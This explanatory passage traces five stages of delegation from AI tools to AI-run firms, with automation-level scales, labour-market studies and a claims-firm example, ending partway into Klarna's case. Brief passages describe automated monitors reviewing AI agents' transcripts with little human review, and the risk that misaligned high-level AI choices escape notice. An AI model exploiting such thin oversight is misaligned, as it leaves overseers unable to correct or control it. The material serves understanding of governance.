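# Stages of delegation from AI tools to AI-run organizations

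## What organizations delegate and the stages in outline

Delegation means giving a person or a system the right to do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. Companies, governments and charities all depend on it. In a typical company, the owners delegate to a board, the board to a chief executive, and the chief executive to managers, who delegate to staff. In the 2020s, companies also began to delegate to artificial intelligence (AI). They started with chatbots that draft and summarize text, then moved on to AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, running software or spending money. A company could in principle extend this rank by rank until AI made most of the decisions at every level. The gains and losses would depend partly on what purpose each rank had served.

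### Why organizations have hierarchies

Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, distinguish two difficulties of working together. People's goals may differ, so each person needs a reason to do what the others want. Even when everyone wants the same thing, coordinating takes time and energy, because people have to talk, write, read and think. This second difficulty explains much of how organizations are structured. Nobody can take in everything that happens in a large firm, so firms divide up the work and the decisions and pass them down.

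Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the same essay, extracted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015), he gave designers a rule: a computer or a new department relieves the rest of the organization only if it takes in more information than it sends out. The rule is a good test for an AI agent, which saves a manager's attention if it reads 500 files and passes on the three that need a decision, but uses it up if it writes 500 reports. There is some sign that AI is saving attention. *Organization Design for Complex Worlds* (2026) cites a finding that firms which invest in AI tend to have flatter hierarchies, and interprets it as consistent with AI reducing the demands on attention in the upper ranks.

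Managers can cover more decisions by dividing the work. In a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom that Garicano and Prat describe, each manager has little time, studies only a few units and allocates resources to them, so a firm with more managers spends more hours studying its decisions. Managers can also save their time for hard cases. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that when it is difficult to find out who knows the answer to a problem, a natural arrangement is for production workers to learn the common problems and pass unusual ones to specialists.

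Layers of management also serve as checks. Garicano and Prat describe an example from Sah and Stiglitz in which each evaluator approves a proposal with probability *s*. If two evaluators must both approve it, the firm accepts it with probability *s*². If either can approve it alone, the probability is 2*s* − *s*². When *s* = 0.6, the probability is 36% if both must approve and 84% if either can. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. So a firm that removes a layer saves salaries and time but loses a check, unless something else replaces it.

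### An example firm of 1,111 people

A firm that settles insurance claims might have 1,000 frontline workers, meaning people who directly make or deliver what the organization provides and have no subordinates. In this firm, they read claims, phone customers and approve payments. Each of the 100 supervisors manages ten workers, each of the ten directors manages ten supervisors, and one chief executive manages the directors, for a total of 1,111 people.

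A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager, and in this firm it is ten at every level. The number of people at any level is the product of the spans above it, so the levels below the chief executive have 10, 100 and 1,000 people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical model of when firms replace people with AI, uses the same arithmetic. Because spans multiply, small changes in span have large effects on the number of managers. Counting the chief executive, the firm would need 201 managers for the same 1,000 frontline workers if the span were six, and 33 if it were 32.

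Ten direct reports per manager is a fair round number for the United States. *Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, put the average at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. The median manager had only five or six, because a minority of very large teams pulls the average up.

A layer is one rank between the frontline and the chief executive. This firm has two, the supervisors and the directors. Both are middle managers, meaning that they have managers or executives above them and staff below, and they assign, coordinate and report on work. The ten directors run departments and are not members of the board of directors. Executives are at the top of the hierarchy and set strategy, budgets and senior appointments. The chief executive is the only one in this small firm. The board is above the chief executive and can hire and dismiss them. Shareholders usually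 elect its members, who are not among the 1,111.

### Five stages of delegation

AI could take over work in this firm in five stages, which differ in who instructs it, who checks it and who could stop it.

| Stage | Who gives the instructions | Who checks the result | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a tool that staff use | The member of staff | The same person, then the supervisor | The user, at once |
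| 2. AI does frontline jobs | Supervisors | Supervisors, on samples and exceptions | Supervisors and directors, if someone else can do the work |
| 3. AI coordinates the work | The chief executive, through goals and budgets | Mostly other AI; people read summaries | The chief executive |
| 4. AI makes executive decisions | The board | The board, after the event | The board |
| 5. AI-run organization | Nobody from day to day; owners may state a purpose | AI | Owners, the board, courts and regulators, at least on paper |

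At the first stage all 1,111 people keep their jobs. A claims handler pastes in a medical report, asks for a summary and decides what to pay. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes this kind of use as the dominant one today and says it spread fast because nobody has to redesign the workflow. The gains stay small for the same reason. A claim that AI summarizes in a minute may still wait a week for a supervisor's signature. How carefully the output is checked depends on the user. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, 86% said they treat its output as a starting point, not a final answer, though this figure is self-reported.

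The firm reaches the second stage when agents settle claims from start to finish, and most of the 1,000 frontline jobs disappear or change. The supervisors now write the agents' instructions, set limits (such as requiring a person to approve any payment above $5,000), and review samples and unusual cases. A supervisor can still switch an agent off, but the firm may struggle to manage without it if no employee has settled a claim for some years.

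At the third stage AI does the work of supervisors and directors. It decides which claim goes where, moves capacity between departments, chases delays and reports upwards. It may coordinate agents or 1,000 people. When it coordinates people, this is usually called algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The chief executive still sets the goals but learns what is going on mainly from the system he or she is meant to supervise. AI also now reviews most of the work of other AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the AI developer Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people review about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts, flagged or not.

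In the fourth stage, delegation extends to the chief executive's own decisions, such as which kinds of claims business to pursue, how to split the budget, and whom to appoint. The board sets goals and judges the results at its meetings, after most of the decisions have taken effect. Pistillo and colleagues, who write about AI companies delegating research to their own agents, argue that reviewers may find it harder to spot choices that are flawed or misaligned (serving goals nobody intended) in high-level decisions than in narrow operational tasks. The board can take the powers back if it can find a person who understands the firm well enough to use them.

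The fifth stage is the AI-run organization, in which AI makes most frontline, managerial and executive decisions, whether or not people own the organization or hold titles in it. The fourth stage could leave 1,110 people taking orders from an AI executive, but in the fifth, hardly anyone is inside the firm to notice a mistake or refuse an instruction. Owners and courts could still close the firm down. But people can keep formal authority, the recognized right to make or overturn a decision, after they have lost real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

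If the firm went through the stages in order and dismissed everyone it no longer needed, its headcount would fall from 1,111 to 111, then to 1, then to 0. The first cut would remove 90% of the staff without changing the firm's direction, while the last would remove one person, the only employee who set strategy.

Real firms are unlikely to be this orderly. A firm's claims department might run on agents while its lawyers use AI only for first drafts. A delivery company can let software coordinate its couriers, which is third-stage delegation, while people still deliver all the parcels. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes three phases, in which AI first assists people, then joins teams and takes on tasks at their direction, and finally runs whole processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. Microsoft expects many organizations to be in all three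 at once. Pistillo and colleagues classify delegation by function instead of rank, separating the execution of work, the review of work and decision-making. Their division makes it clear that a firm may delegate review well before it delegates decisions, which a ranking can obscure.

### OpenAI's five levels

An early statement of the end point came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which in July 2024 showed its employees a scale for tracking progress in AI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* and TechCentral, which carried Bloomberg's original report, describe five levels:

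1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems about as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can act for a user over several days.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

OpenAI's executives placed the company at level 1 at the time, close to level 2, and regarded the list as a work in progress.

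The scale ranks what a system can do but doesn't specify who is in charge of it. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI's levels nor a similar set from Google DeepMind referred to systems acting on their own initiative without human direction. DeepMind's levels run from "emerging" to "superhuman," and Goldman (2024) observed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that none of them covers the work of an organization.

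A system's capability does not determine how much people delegate to it. Owners could keep a level 5 system at the first stage by approving each of its actions, and a reckless owner could give a much weaker system the chief executive's powers tomorrow. The levels also may not have to arrive in order, since the claims firm could run for years without inventing anything. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) addresses control more directly. It grades business models as human-driven, hybrid or AI-driven, with people giving up strategic control as the AI gains agency.

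OpenAI's leaders have since said they intend to keep people in charge of setting direction and making trade-offs. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." The same essay lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

### Where firms stand in late 2026

Most American businesses were not using AI in the spring of 2026, and those that did were mostly at the first stage. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of users at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Users tend to be large. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI in some business function accounted for 32% of employment. Second-stage work is spreading mainly among the biggest companies. Tinkoff,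 Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. Trust in agents has not grown with their use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that among organizations already deploying autonomous agents, the share that let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, though a change in who answered may explain part of such a fast drop. As for the third stage, 41% of employees in a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry said their companies had cut management layers in the past year, but firms cut managers for many reasons,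 and Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, judged such flattening "far from mainstream". AI developers have gone furthest. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code that the company adopts and led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, while people at the leading developers still set the broad direction and make the major go/no-go decisions.

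## Scales for grading how much a machine is allowed to decide

The five stages describe a whole firm, but most research on handing decisions to machines concerns one person working with one machine. This research comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people use equipment. It usually describes machines by their level of automation, a grade for how much of a task or decision the machine does rather than the person. Pilots and power plant operators were working with such machines decades before offices had AI agents, so there is some evidence on how people cope as the level rises. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the grades are useful.

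### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed ways for an operator to control an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors from a distance, with varying amounts of computer help. Its table of ten levels ran to three pages, and later writers usually shorten it. The short version fits almost any decision, including those made in an office. Suppose a clerk in accounts at the claims firm of 1,111 people has to deal with a $12,000 invoice from a garage that repairs the firm's customers' cars.

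1. The computer gives no help. The clerk reads the invoice, decides what to do and sends the money.
2. The computer lists all the options, such as paying now, paying on the due date, paying part or disputing the bill.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one option, such as paying on the due date.
5. It pays if the clerk approves. **This is the last level at which the computer needs approval.**
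6. It announces the payment, then makes it unless the clerk objects within a set time.
7. It pays, then always tells the clerk. **This is the last level at which it always reports.**
8. It pays, and tells the clerk only if the clerk asks.
9. It pays, and tells the clerk only if it judges that the clerk should know.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the clerk.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the clerk does nothing. If the clerk is ill, the garage waits for its money at level 5, but at level 6 the payment goes out, even if a fraudster has written in with new bank details and will receive it. At level 7 the system tells the clerk after it has paid, perhaps soon enough for the clerk to ask the bank to recall the money. At level 8 it tells the clerk only if asked, and a clerk who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

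Other steps matter much less. Going from level 2 to level 3 saves the clerk from reading a few lines. Because the steps differ so much in importance, an average level across many tasks would be hard to interpret.

### Four functions within one decision

Settling the invoice involves finding the repair order, checking it against the bill, deciding whether to pay and sending the money. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided such work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation.

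The claims firm might let software collect and compare the documents on its own, recommend what to do, and send the transfer automatically once the clerk approves. Another firm might have its clerk phone the garage to confirm the bank details, then let the software decide whether to pay. Both firms have partly automated the payment, but only the second has delegated the decision to software.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who no longer compares invoices with repair orders has to judge whether the software compares them properly, which takes a different skill and is probably duller.

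### Performance when the automation fails

A person who rarely does a task may do it badly when the machine breaks down. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, use the term "lumberjack effect" for the resulting trade-off, in which more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

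Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which pooled 18 experiments. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one by amount of automation and by performance, then correlated the rankings on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average correlation of +0.51. In the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34. More automation also tended to reduce people's workload and their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on in the system, though the results for both were inconsistent across experiments.

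The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went beyond analyzing information and began to help choose an action. Across six experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six measured that performance. If the correlation holds, the clerk's ability to cope could start to decline at level 4, when the software starts recommending payments but the clerk still has all the authority.

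In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubt that the result applies to skilled people in complex jobs. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. Of these, one found that automation helped routine performance, one found that it hurt, and two found no effect. Three measured situation awareness, and none found a loss. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Four experiments are too few to rule the effect out, but they give control room designers little reason to rely on it.

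In 2019 the same two critics published a test with professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator, using software that guided the crews through procedures. They found no loss of performance at higher levels of automation, and situation awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure of the plant, a stuck valve, rather than a failure of the software, which kept working and should have helped the crews deal with the valve. They also objected that the study had no measure of routine performance and perhaps too few crews, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They conceded that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and called the question open for such workplaces. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied and kept to their skeptical conclusions. Others still rely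 on the effect despite the dispute. Johnson (2025), for example, describes the trade-offs as clear.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may be useful in simple work environments. Processing invoices is more like the laboratory tasks than running a reactor is, so the clerk's firm has some reason to expect trouble if the software fails after years of good service. The experiments offer little guidance about directors or chief executives, whose work resembles neither the laboratory tasks nor running a reactor.

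### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, objected in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. It wanted a framework with three facets instead. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) lists "cognitive echelon," or scope of control, as one of them. The board still thought the military was using too little automation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), and by autonomy it meant the automation of a particular function within programmed limits.

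Several airlines started with rigid definitions of automation levels and later dropped them, according to a working group's 2013 report on cockpit automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning cite. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes.

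Another problem is that autonomy can mean either needing no help or having freedom to choose. An agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month without help may have no control over which ones to pay, while a planning system that needs constant help from staff may determine which markets the firm enters. A single scale cannot rank these two systems. More automation can also give people more control, as when a firm adds an automatic check for duplicate bills and a spending cap that only the finance director can raise.

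David Kaber, a human factors researcher, defended levels by arguing that the scales are handy and that designers have nothing better. He also pointed out that SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, had adopted levels for self-driving cars. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that SAE's scale leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended levels as part of a trade-off model that designers can simplify or elaborate as needed.

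The critics argue convincingly that a level is a poor guide to how a skilled crew will perform. They are less convincing about levels as descriptions, because a level can still make clear whether a machine needs approval before it acts. Recent scales for AI agents mostly use levels to describe this.

### Scales for AI agents

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition, and they treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which systems differ. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement. They regard it as a design choice separate from the agent's ability.

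Their five levels are five roles for the user:

- An **operator** does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A **collaborator** shares the planning and the work, and can take over any part at any time.
- A **consultant** gives advice and preferences to an agent that does most of the planning and work. The consultant can ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action.
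- An **observer** can read the log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

The last two roles differ less than they appear to. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve whatever they are sent. They also observe that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate when they give the agent new tools or a new setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it with no user involved, then add involvement until it passed. The test's weakness is that it measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring ability, and Feng and colleagues had wanted to keep ability separate from level.

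*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving each system two grades. The paper comes from the oil company ExxonMobil, which uses the scheme to review its own AI projects. The capability grade runs from C1 to C5, with examples rising from a simple tool to an adviser, a junior operator, a senior operator and a plant manager. The permission grade runs from A1, informally called "hands on," to A5, or "mind off." A system's capability grade limits how high its permission grade can be. Reviewers then consider how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would answer for them, and they lower the permission grade until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

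The garage's invoice would go through the two scales like this:

| Level | User's role | Firm's permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: the clerk runs the process and asks the agent for help with parts of it | Hands on: the agent does one small task, such as reading the invoice, when the clerk calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: the clerk and the agent divide up the checks, and the clerk can take over any of them | Instructions on: the agent recommends paying, and the clerk pays |
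| 3 | Consultant: the agent handles the invoice and asks whether poor work justifies a deduction | Eyes on: the agent pays under supervision, with the clerk's approval or a way to undo the payment |
| 4 | Approver: the agent prepares the payment and asks the clerk to sign it off | Mind on: people set a budget and rules, and the agent pays without asking about each bill |
| 5 | Observer: the clerk can read the log or switch the agent off | Mind off: the firm sets a policy, and the agent runs supplier payments under it |

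The same level number can mean different things on different scales. The $12,000 payment waits for the clerk's signature at level 4 on the first scale, but not at level 4 on the second. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it waits at level 5 but not at level 6 or higher. A buyer therefore learns very little when a supplier advertises a "level 4 agent". The permission scale also has an odd step near the bottom, because an A1 agent can carry out small tasks while an A2 agent only gives advice.

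Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone (C4), but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so people supervise it and approve the important steps (A3). The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but the company only lets it advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. These cases illustrate the method but don't test whether it prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

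By the same reasoning, the claims firm might let an agent pay small bills from garages the firm has used for years, but require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. Transfers are hard to reverse, and a changed account number is a common sign of fraud.

### Why grading tasks does not grade an organization

These scales grade a machine's part in a task, not who decided the task was worth doing. Suppose the claims firm keeps all supplier payments at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so a person must approve each one. The clerk checks that the garage's bill matches the repair order and approves it. But one AI system wrote the order, and another chose the garage after a third calculated that the firm would save money by repairing older cars instead of writing them off.

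Each of those steps could also have a human approver. One person confirms that the garage meets the repair policy, and another confirms that the policy follows from the forecast. Every approver can refuse an item, but none has the job of asking whether the firm should be repairing old cars. An auditor who graded the tasks would put every one at level 5, even though no person had chosen the policy.

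Someone who can only refuse a machine's choice also has less control than someone who makes the choice. The clerk sees one bill and can stop it, but can't see the garages the system rejected or propose a different policy. This limit would remain even if approvers had unlimited time and no automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine suggests).

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its autonomy. Its goal scale runs from agents with no goal to agents that can generate their own goals and interpret vague instructions. An agent that processes invoices could have full autonomy and a very simple goal. An agent that drafts strategy could work out for itself what the firm should aim at, yet have little autonomy because the chief executive reads every draft. The invoice agent would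 look more worrying on a scale of autonomy alone, but the strategy agent may have far more influence over the firm's direction.

The approver may also be an AI. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that an agent may take direction from another AI system. This makes sense for engineers, because agents often call on other agents. But it means that a treasury agent can count as the proper approver for every large transfer a payments agent makes, and the treasury agent may itself answer to a third agent. Even though the grade is correct at every link, someone has to follow the chain to the end to find out whether it includes a person.

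Modest permissions can also add up to a large one. In ExxonMobil's drilling data system, each component rated C3, but the whole rated C4 because a supervising agent could combine finding a gap, diagnosing the cause and repairing it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers should grade the combined system. The same applies to permissions in a firm. Suppose a forecasting agent may only advise, a buying agent may place orders of up to $5,000 based on its forecasts, and a payments agent may pay any bill that matches an order. If the buying agent places 300 orders a month, the three agents together can spend up to $1.5 million a month without a person choosing any of the purchases.

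A high grade can also mislead, because people can still direct a firm whose software acts on its own. For example, software at level 8 could pay every garage bill without telling anyone, while the firm's managers choose the garages, argue about the repair policy and read the accounts each month.

Even the top grades on the newer scales assume that people keep some control. At "mind off," people write the policy before the agent starts work, and Feng and colleagues' observer has an off switch. Neither scale has a grade for a firm in which AI writes the policy and decides when to use the off switch.

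## From assisting staff to doing their jobs

The claims firm could move from the first stage to the second without anyone deciding to. At first, AI drafts a letter and a claims handler edits it. Later, an agent reads the claim, calculates the payment and writes the letter, and the handler reviews the result. One handler then supervises many agents and checks only a sample of claims and the unusual cases. When another handler resigns, the firm leaves the job unfilled.

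### Why checking becomes the main cost

Suppose a handler needs 40 minutes to settle a claim by hand and 10 minutes to check an agent's settlement. If half the agent's settlements are usable, the handler checks all of them and redoes half, which takes an average of 30 minutes per claim and saves only a quarter of the handler's time. If 95% are usable, the average falls to 12 minutes, 10 of which are spent checking.

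A better agent can save only two more minutes per claim, while checking fewer claims can save far more. If the handler checks one claim in ten, the average time per claim falls to just over a minute, but the firm sends out 45 wrong settlements for every 1,000 claims. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes cost and who notices them.

Until an agent is reliable, its work may save little time even when much of it is good. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The best two met 65% of Epoch's criteria for an employee's work, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the result every time. But Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because a model usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates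 that step. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer and older models met the standard for an employee's work.

### Drago's argument about hiring

Companies can shrink without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer people. Drago's *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an essay later superseded by a longer series, argues that large office employers will use this option first. His model covers firms with more than about 500 employees that hire graduates every year, give them simple work, and promote some of them as older staff leave. When agents can do entry-level work for half the cost or less, with some steering, the easiest response is to hire fewer graduates.

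The reduction can be fast. If 15% of the claims firm's 1,000 handlers leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, 444 remain after five years, and no manager has had to choose whom to dismiss or explain a layoff to the press.

Drago expects dismissals later, perhaps after a recession or a bad quarter, as agents improve and competitors cut costs. AI then replaces staff layer by layer from the bottom up until only the executives are left, and in the most speculative version it replaces them too. He assumes that AI keeps improving and that no law, union or reluctant manager stops the process. He also accepts that some functions will be automated sooner than others, so a firm may have several pyramids that change at different speeds.

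The argument is strongest on the first step, which needs only modestly capable agents and ordinary staff turnover, while the later steps need much more. A firm that stops hiring juniors is also betting on AI, because it will have fewer people to promote in ten years. Drago thinks observant firms will conclude that they won't need those people. If progress stalls, they will have to hire experienced managers from competitors that may have made the same bet.

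### The Remote Labor Index

How soon firms can take these steps depends on how much work AI can do from start to finish. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, video production, product design and data analysis. Most came from professionals on Upwork. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed for the work, and what a professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

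An AI agent gets the same brief and files as a human professional. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

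The rate then rose quickly. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

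Better models only partly explain the higher scores. By the time of the 15.8% result, the testers were giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. A company could set up its own agents the same way, so the scores are a fair guide to what AI can do with good support, though a worse guide to what an employee gets from a chatbot.

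The index also leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team. For example, it covers only half the job of a claims handler who spends half the day on the phone. On the projects it does cover, the best model still fails more than half the time.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful on projects that take professionals longer, so firms cannot simply hand over the short projects first. Agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Many jobs mix both kinds of task, so a firm may automate most of an employee's hours and still need that person for the remaining tasks.

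### Software, where AI does most of the writing

Software developers have moved furthest from using AI for drafts to handing it whole tasks. Infobae reported that, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic sells the model and employs some of its most expert users, so it is probably ahead of most firms.

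A more ordinary company reached a similar share. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the firm adopts them. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of them, and the average developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

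AI use explains at least part of the rise. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. They found that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in everyone's output in early 2026, which could reflect better models or something else. The gain from AI use was large in newer code and small, perhaps zero, in code from before 2022. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so the results are closer to a best case than an average.

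The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, though He and colleagues could not measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain.

AI tools have increased coding activity more than they have increased software releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. MIT Sloan reports that the gains were smaller for projects, which rose by 50%, and releases, which rose by 30%. In four app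 marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to people, firms use only about 2.5% more AI relative to human effort. At this elasticity the two are mostly complements, and cheaper AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

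That benefits reviewers only while firms need them. Firms have the most reason to automate the step that holds up everything else, and the company that He and colleagues studied did so within months. Automated reviewers covered about 19% of changes before the mandate and 84% by the end.

### Junior jobs

If Drago is right, employment should fall first among young people in occupations whose work AI can do, mostly through slower hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tested this using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. A November 2025 revision put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations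 held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was weaker or absent where they use it for assistance.

Dismissals and unfilled vacancies are hard to tell apart in payroll totals. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, mainly because hiring slowed. This closely fits Drago's first step. However, the researchers counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate AI, and such firms may have had other reasons to change whom they hired.

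Critics have questioned the timing, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back before most firms made serious use of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in part by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit the whole firm equally, and by showing that the pattern remains when technology companies are excluded. Neither check rules out a shock that hits junior staff hardest.

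Broader studies have found little effect. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution concluded in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing unusually fast. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both results are compatible with a drop in employment among people in their early twenties, who are a small part of the workforce. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 had slowed.

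The evidence suggests that junior hiring has declined in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably one cause, though how much of the decline it explains is still uncertain. The decline is easy to overlook because layoff figures don't include people who were never hired.

### Klarna's partial reversal

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. By Klarna's estimate, the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

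Klarna had largely stopped hiring a few months earlier and was letting its workforce shrink as people left. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so the company could reduce their number by buying less of the service.

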